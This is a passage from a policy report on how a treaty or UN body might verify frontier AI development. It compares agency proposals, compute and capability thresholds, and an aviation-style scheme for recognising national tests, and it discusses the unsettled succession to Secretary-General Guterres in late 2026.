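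Finally, a treaty would have to specify what happens when a company or government refuses access. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, but the United States or China could veto any action against itself. A better procedure might set a short deadline for granting access, after which the agency would tell every member that it could not verify compliance. Members could then stop buying the developer's new models. The United States and China could respond more strongly to each other, since either could suspend inspections of its own laboratories until the other allowed them again. This might persuade both to cooperate, but it could also end the whole arrangement after one dispute.

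### Which agency proposals need the UN

Proposals for an international body differ in what would trigger its powers and in who would have to create it.

| Proposal | When it would act | What it would do | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | When training passes a computing threshold | Audit developers and pause unsafe work | A few states, including those with the leading developers |
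| The Finnish and Norwegian call | When a model passes an agreed level of ability | Set standards, verify compliance and convene states | UN members, for the agency |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's platform | No single threshold | Set standards and oversee how states apply them | The General Assembly |
| PassBlue's evaluation unit | Before a company releases a frontier model | Test the model | The UN and the companies |

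A computing threshold is easier to apply than one based on ability, because a developer knows in advance whether a model will cross it. But it can miss a smaller model that better methods have made dangerous. A threshold based on ability is closer to the danger itself, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. A treaty could use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to restrict. Inspectors would still need to check some models below the computing threshold.

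Only the few states where frontier training takes place need to agree to limit it, so the UN would add little to their first agreement. The UN would be more useful for duties that apply to every state, such as reporting incidents or keeping dangerous models away from criminals, because many governments would prefer inspectors who did not answer to Washington or Beijing.

The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the UN's processes could be where small-group and US-Chinese efforts "might eventually meet". That would require the smaller groups to design their agreements so others could join. Negotiators could do this with little effort at the start by publishing their definitions and test methods and stating what a new member would have to accept.

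### Recognising national tests

People who want a UN role can reply that the UN could recognise the findings of national institutes instead of inspecting anything itself, much as governments do in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aircraft and leaves certification to national authorities, which it audits. Other countries generally accept the certificates.

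An AI version might need only a few dozen UN staff. They would agree on test methods with the institutes, check that each institute had the people and access to run the tests, and publish which results met the standard. Barbados could then rely on a British test without hiring its own team. Company secrets would stay with examiners who already see them, and American officials would still be the ones to enter American laboratories.

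This is probably the most realistic way for the UN to support verification in the next few years. Trust would remain a problem, because a national institute may be lenient with its own country's companies. Aviation regulators around the world accepted the American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Investigators later found that American officials had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. An AI arrangement could guard against this by requiring an institute from another country to repeat the most important tests.

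It would also depend on a few institutes and on the companies' cooperation. If a developer refused to take part, the UN would have no finding to recognise. China tests models under its own rules, but other governments could not judge those tests without seeing the methods and results. More countries may want their own testers. Macron told the Assembly in September that "we must build the capacity to audit these models", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

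### No successor to Guterres yet

The next Secretary-General will have to decide how much of this to pursue. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, but the Security Council had not agreed on a successor by 4 December, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*.

In the Council's tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led with 11 votes in favour and four against. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), citing leaked results, reported that two of the votes against her came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, with only one permanent member opposed. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and so knows more than his rivals about managing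 inspectors, had seven in favour and eight against, three of them from permanent members.

Nobody has been chosen as the next Secretary-General, so there is no incoming policy on AI to assess. The candidates' backgrounds are poor evidence of what they would do. For example, Nusseibeh's country supported the Finnish and Norwegian call, but a Secretary-General does not take instructions from her government. Guterres has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to keeping AI under control, according to Mediafax.

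Some diplomats told Business Standard that a UN under-secretary-general might act as caretaker from 1 January if the Council remains divided. A caretaker could keep preparations for the New York Dialogue going, but would be in a weak position to ask governments for $3 billion or press companies to admit examiners. Navarro wants the Assembly to make the next Secretary-General present a plan for paying the UN's bills before any plan for reform. That order would make sense for AI too, because governments are unlikely to give inspection duties to an organisation that may be unable to pay its inspectors.
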